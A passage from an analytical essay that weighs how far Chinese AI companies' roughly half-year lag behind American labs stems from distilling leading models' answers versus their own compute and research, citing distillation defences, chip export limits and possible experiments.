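80,000 Hours says that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. With k = 16, the formula gives a lag of about 13 months. That is twice the lag 80,000 Hours reports, and copying might explain the difference.

But the ratio of 16 compares whole countries, and American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. If the largest American training run is only four times as big as the largest Chinese one, the formula gives a lag of 6.7 months without any distillation, which is almost exactly the reported lag. The calculation shows that a lag of half a year could be expected with or without copying. It doesn't show that copying had no effect, because the growth rates are uncertain and computing power isn't the only thing that matters.

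### What copying would do to a lead

If every company has to train its model in a skill from scratch, a follower pays most of what the leader paid, saving only what published methods allow. The leader can sell its model to anyone, because a rival gains little from seeing the model's answers. The leader's advantage then depends on money, chips and talent.

If a follower can copy the skill by training on the leading model's answers, it pays only for the answers and the training, and the lead lasts only while the leader can deny it access. Selling the model therefore shortens the lead, but withholding it, as Anthropic largely did with Mythos Preview, means giving up income that could pay for the next model. Hanson expected AI projects to trade what their systems had learned, and the campaigns would be a trade of that kind made without the leader's consent.

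How much a company gains from distillation probably varies from skill to skill. A follower still has to pay for a capable base model, since Gudibande and colleagues found that imitating ChatGPT did little for weak ones. After that, distillation can save a lot. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged". Where a company has not yet built its own way of training a skill, a little data from the leading model can improve its model enormously. Elsewhere the gain may be small, and much of companies' use of other models is for routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

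Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, argues that copying also gives a follower a better starting position for developing later models, especially as AI systems take over more of the research. If so, closing off access would stop the follower from copying new skills, but the follower would still benefit from those it had already copied.

The new defences could show how large the effect is. Anthropic announced its measures in October 2026, and OpenAI released its better-protected models in November. Chinese companies' lag should grow in 2027 if they depend on American answers, and stay about the same if they mostly learn for themselves. But the tighter limits on chip sales to China that Washington announced on 16 November could also lengthen the lag. Comparing progress across skills might separate the two causes. A shortage of chips should slow progress in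 nearly everything, while a shortage of answers should do the most harm in coding and tool use, which the campaigns targeted.

If followers regularly match models that were never put on sale as quickly as they match public ones, copying can't be the main reason they keep up. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so Zhipu had little opportunity to learn from its answers, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had similar cyber skills within five months. Anthropic says Zhipu was distilling other Claude models while it developed GLM-5.3. Zhipu reportedly gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills because the defences were too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Ordinary coding answers may have helped, since OpenAI warns that a student model trained on harmless programming work can pick up skills useful for attacks. Even so, Zhipu probably had to develop a good part of the ability itself.

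The most direct evidence would come from training the same base model three times with equal computation, once on a rival's answers, once by reinforcement learning alone and once with both. DeepSeek did part of this with Qwen2.5-32B, comparing training on R1's answers with reinforcement learning alone. If Moonshot or Alibaba ran the full experiment with Claude as the teacher, it would show how much of Anthropic's work they had avoided repeating by using Claude's answers, but a company accused of copying has little reason to publish such a test.

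A Chinese model that stayed ahead of every American one in some field for several months would also be strong evidence that its makers had developed its abilities there themselves. A student model can sometimes beat its teacher by a few points, but it can't copy a skill that no other model has. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.
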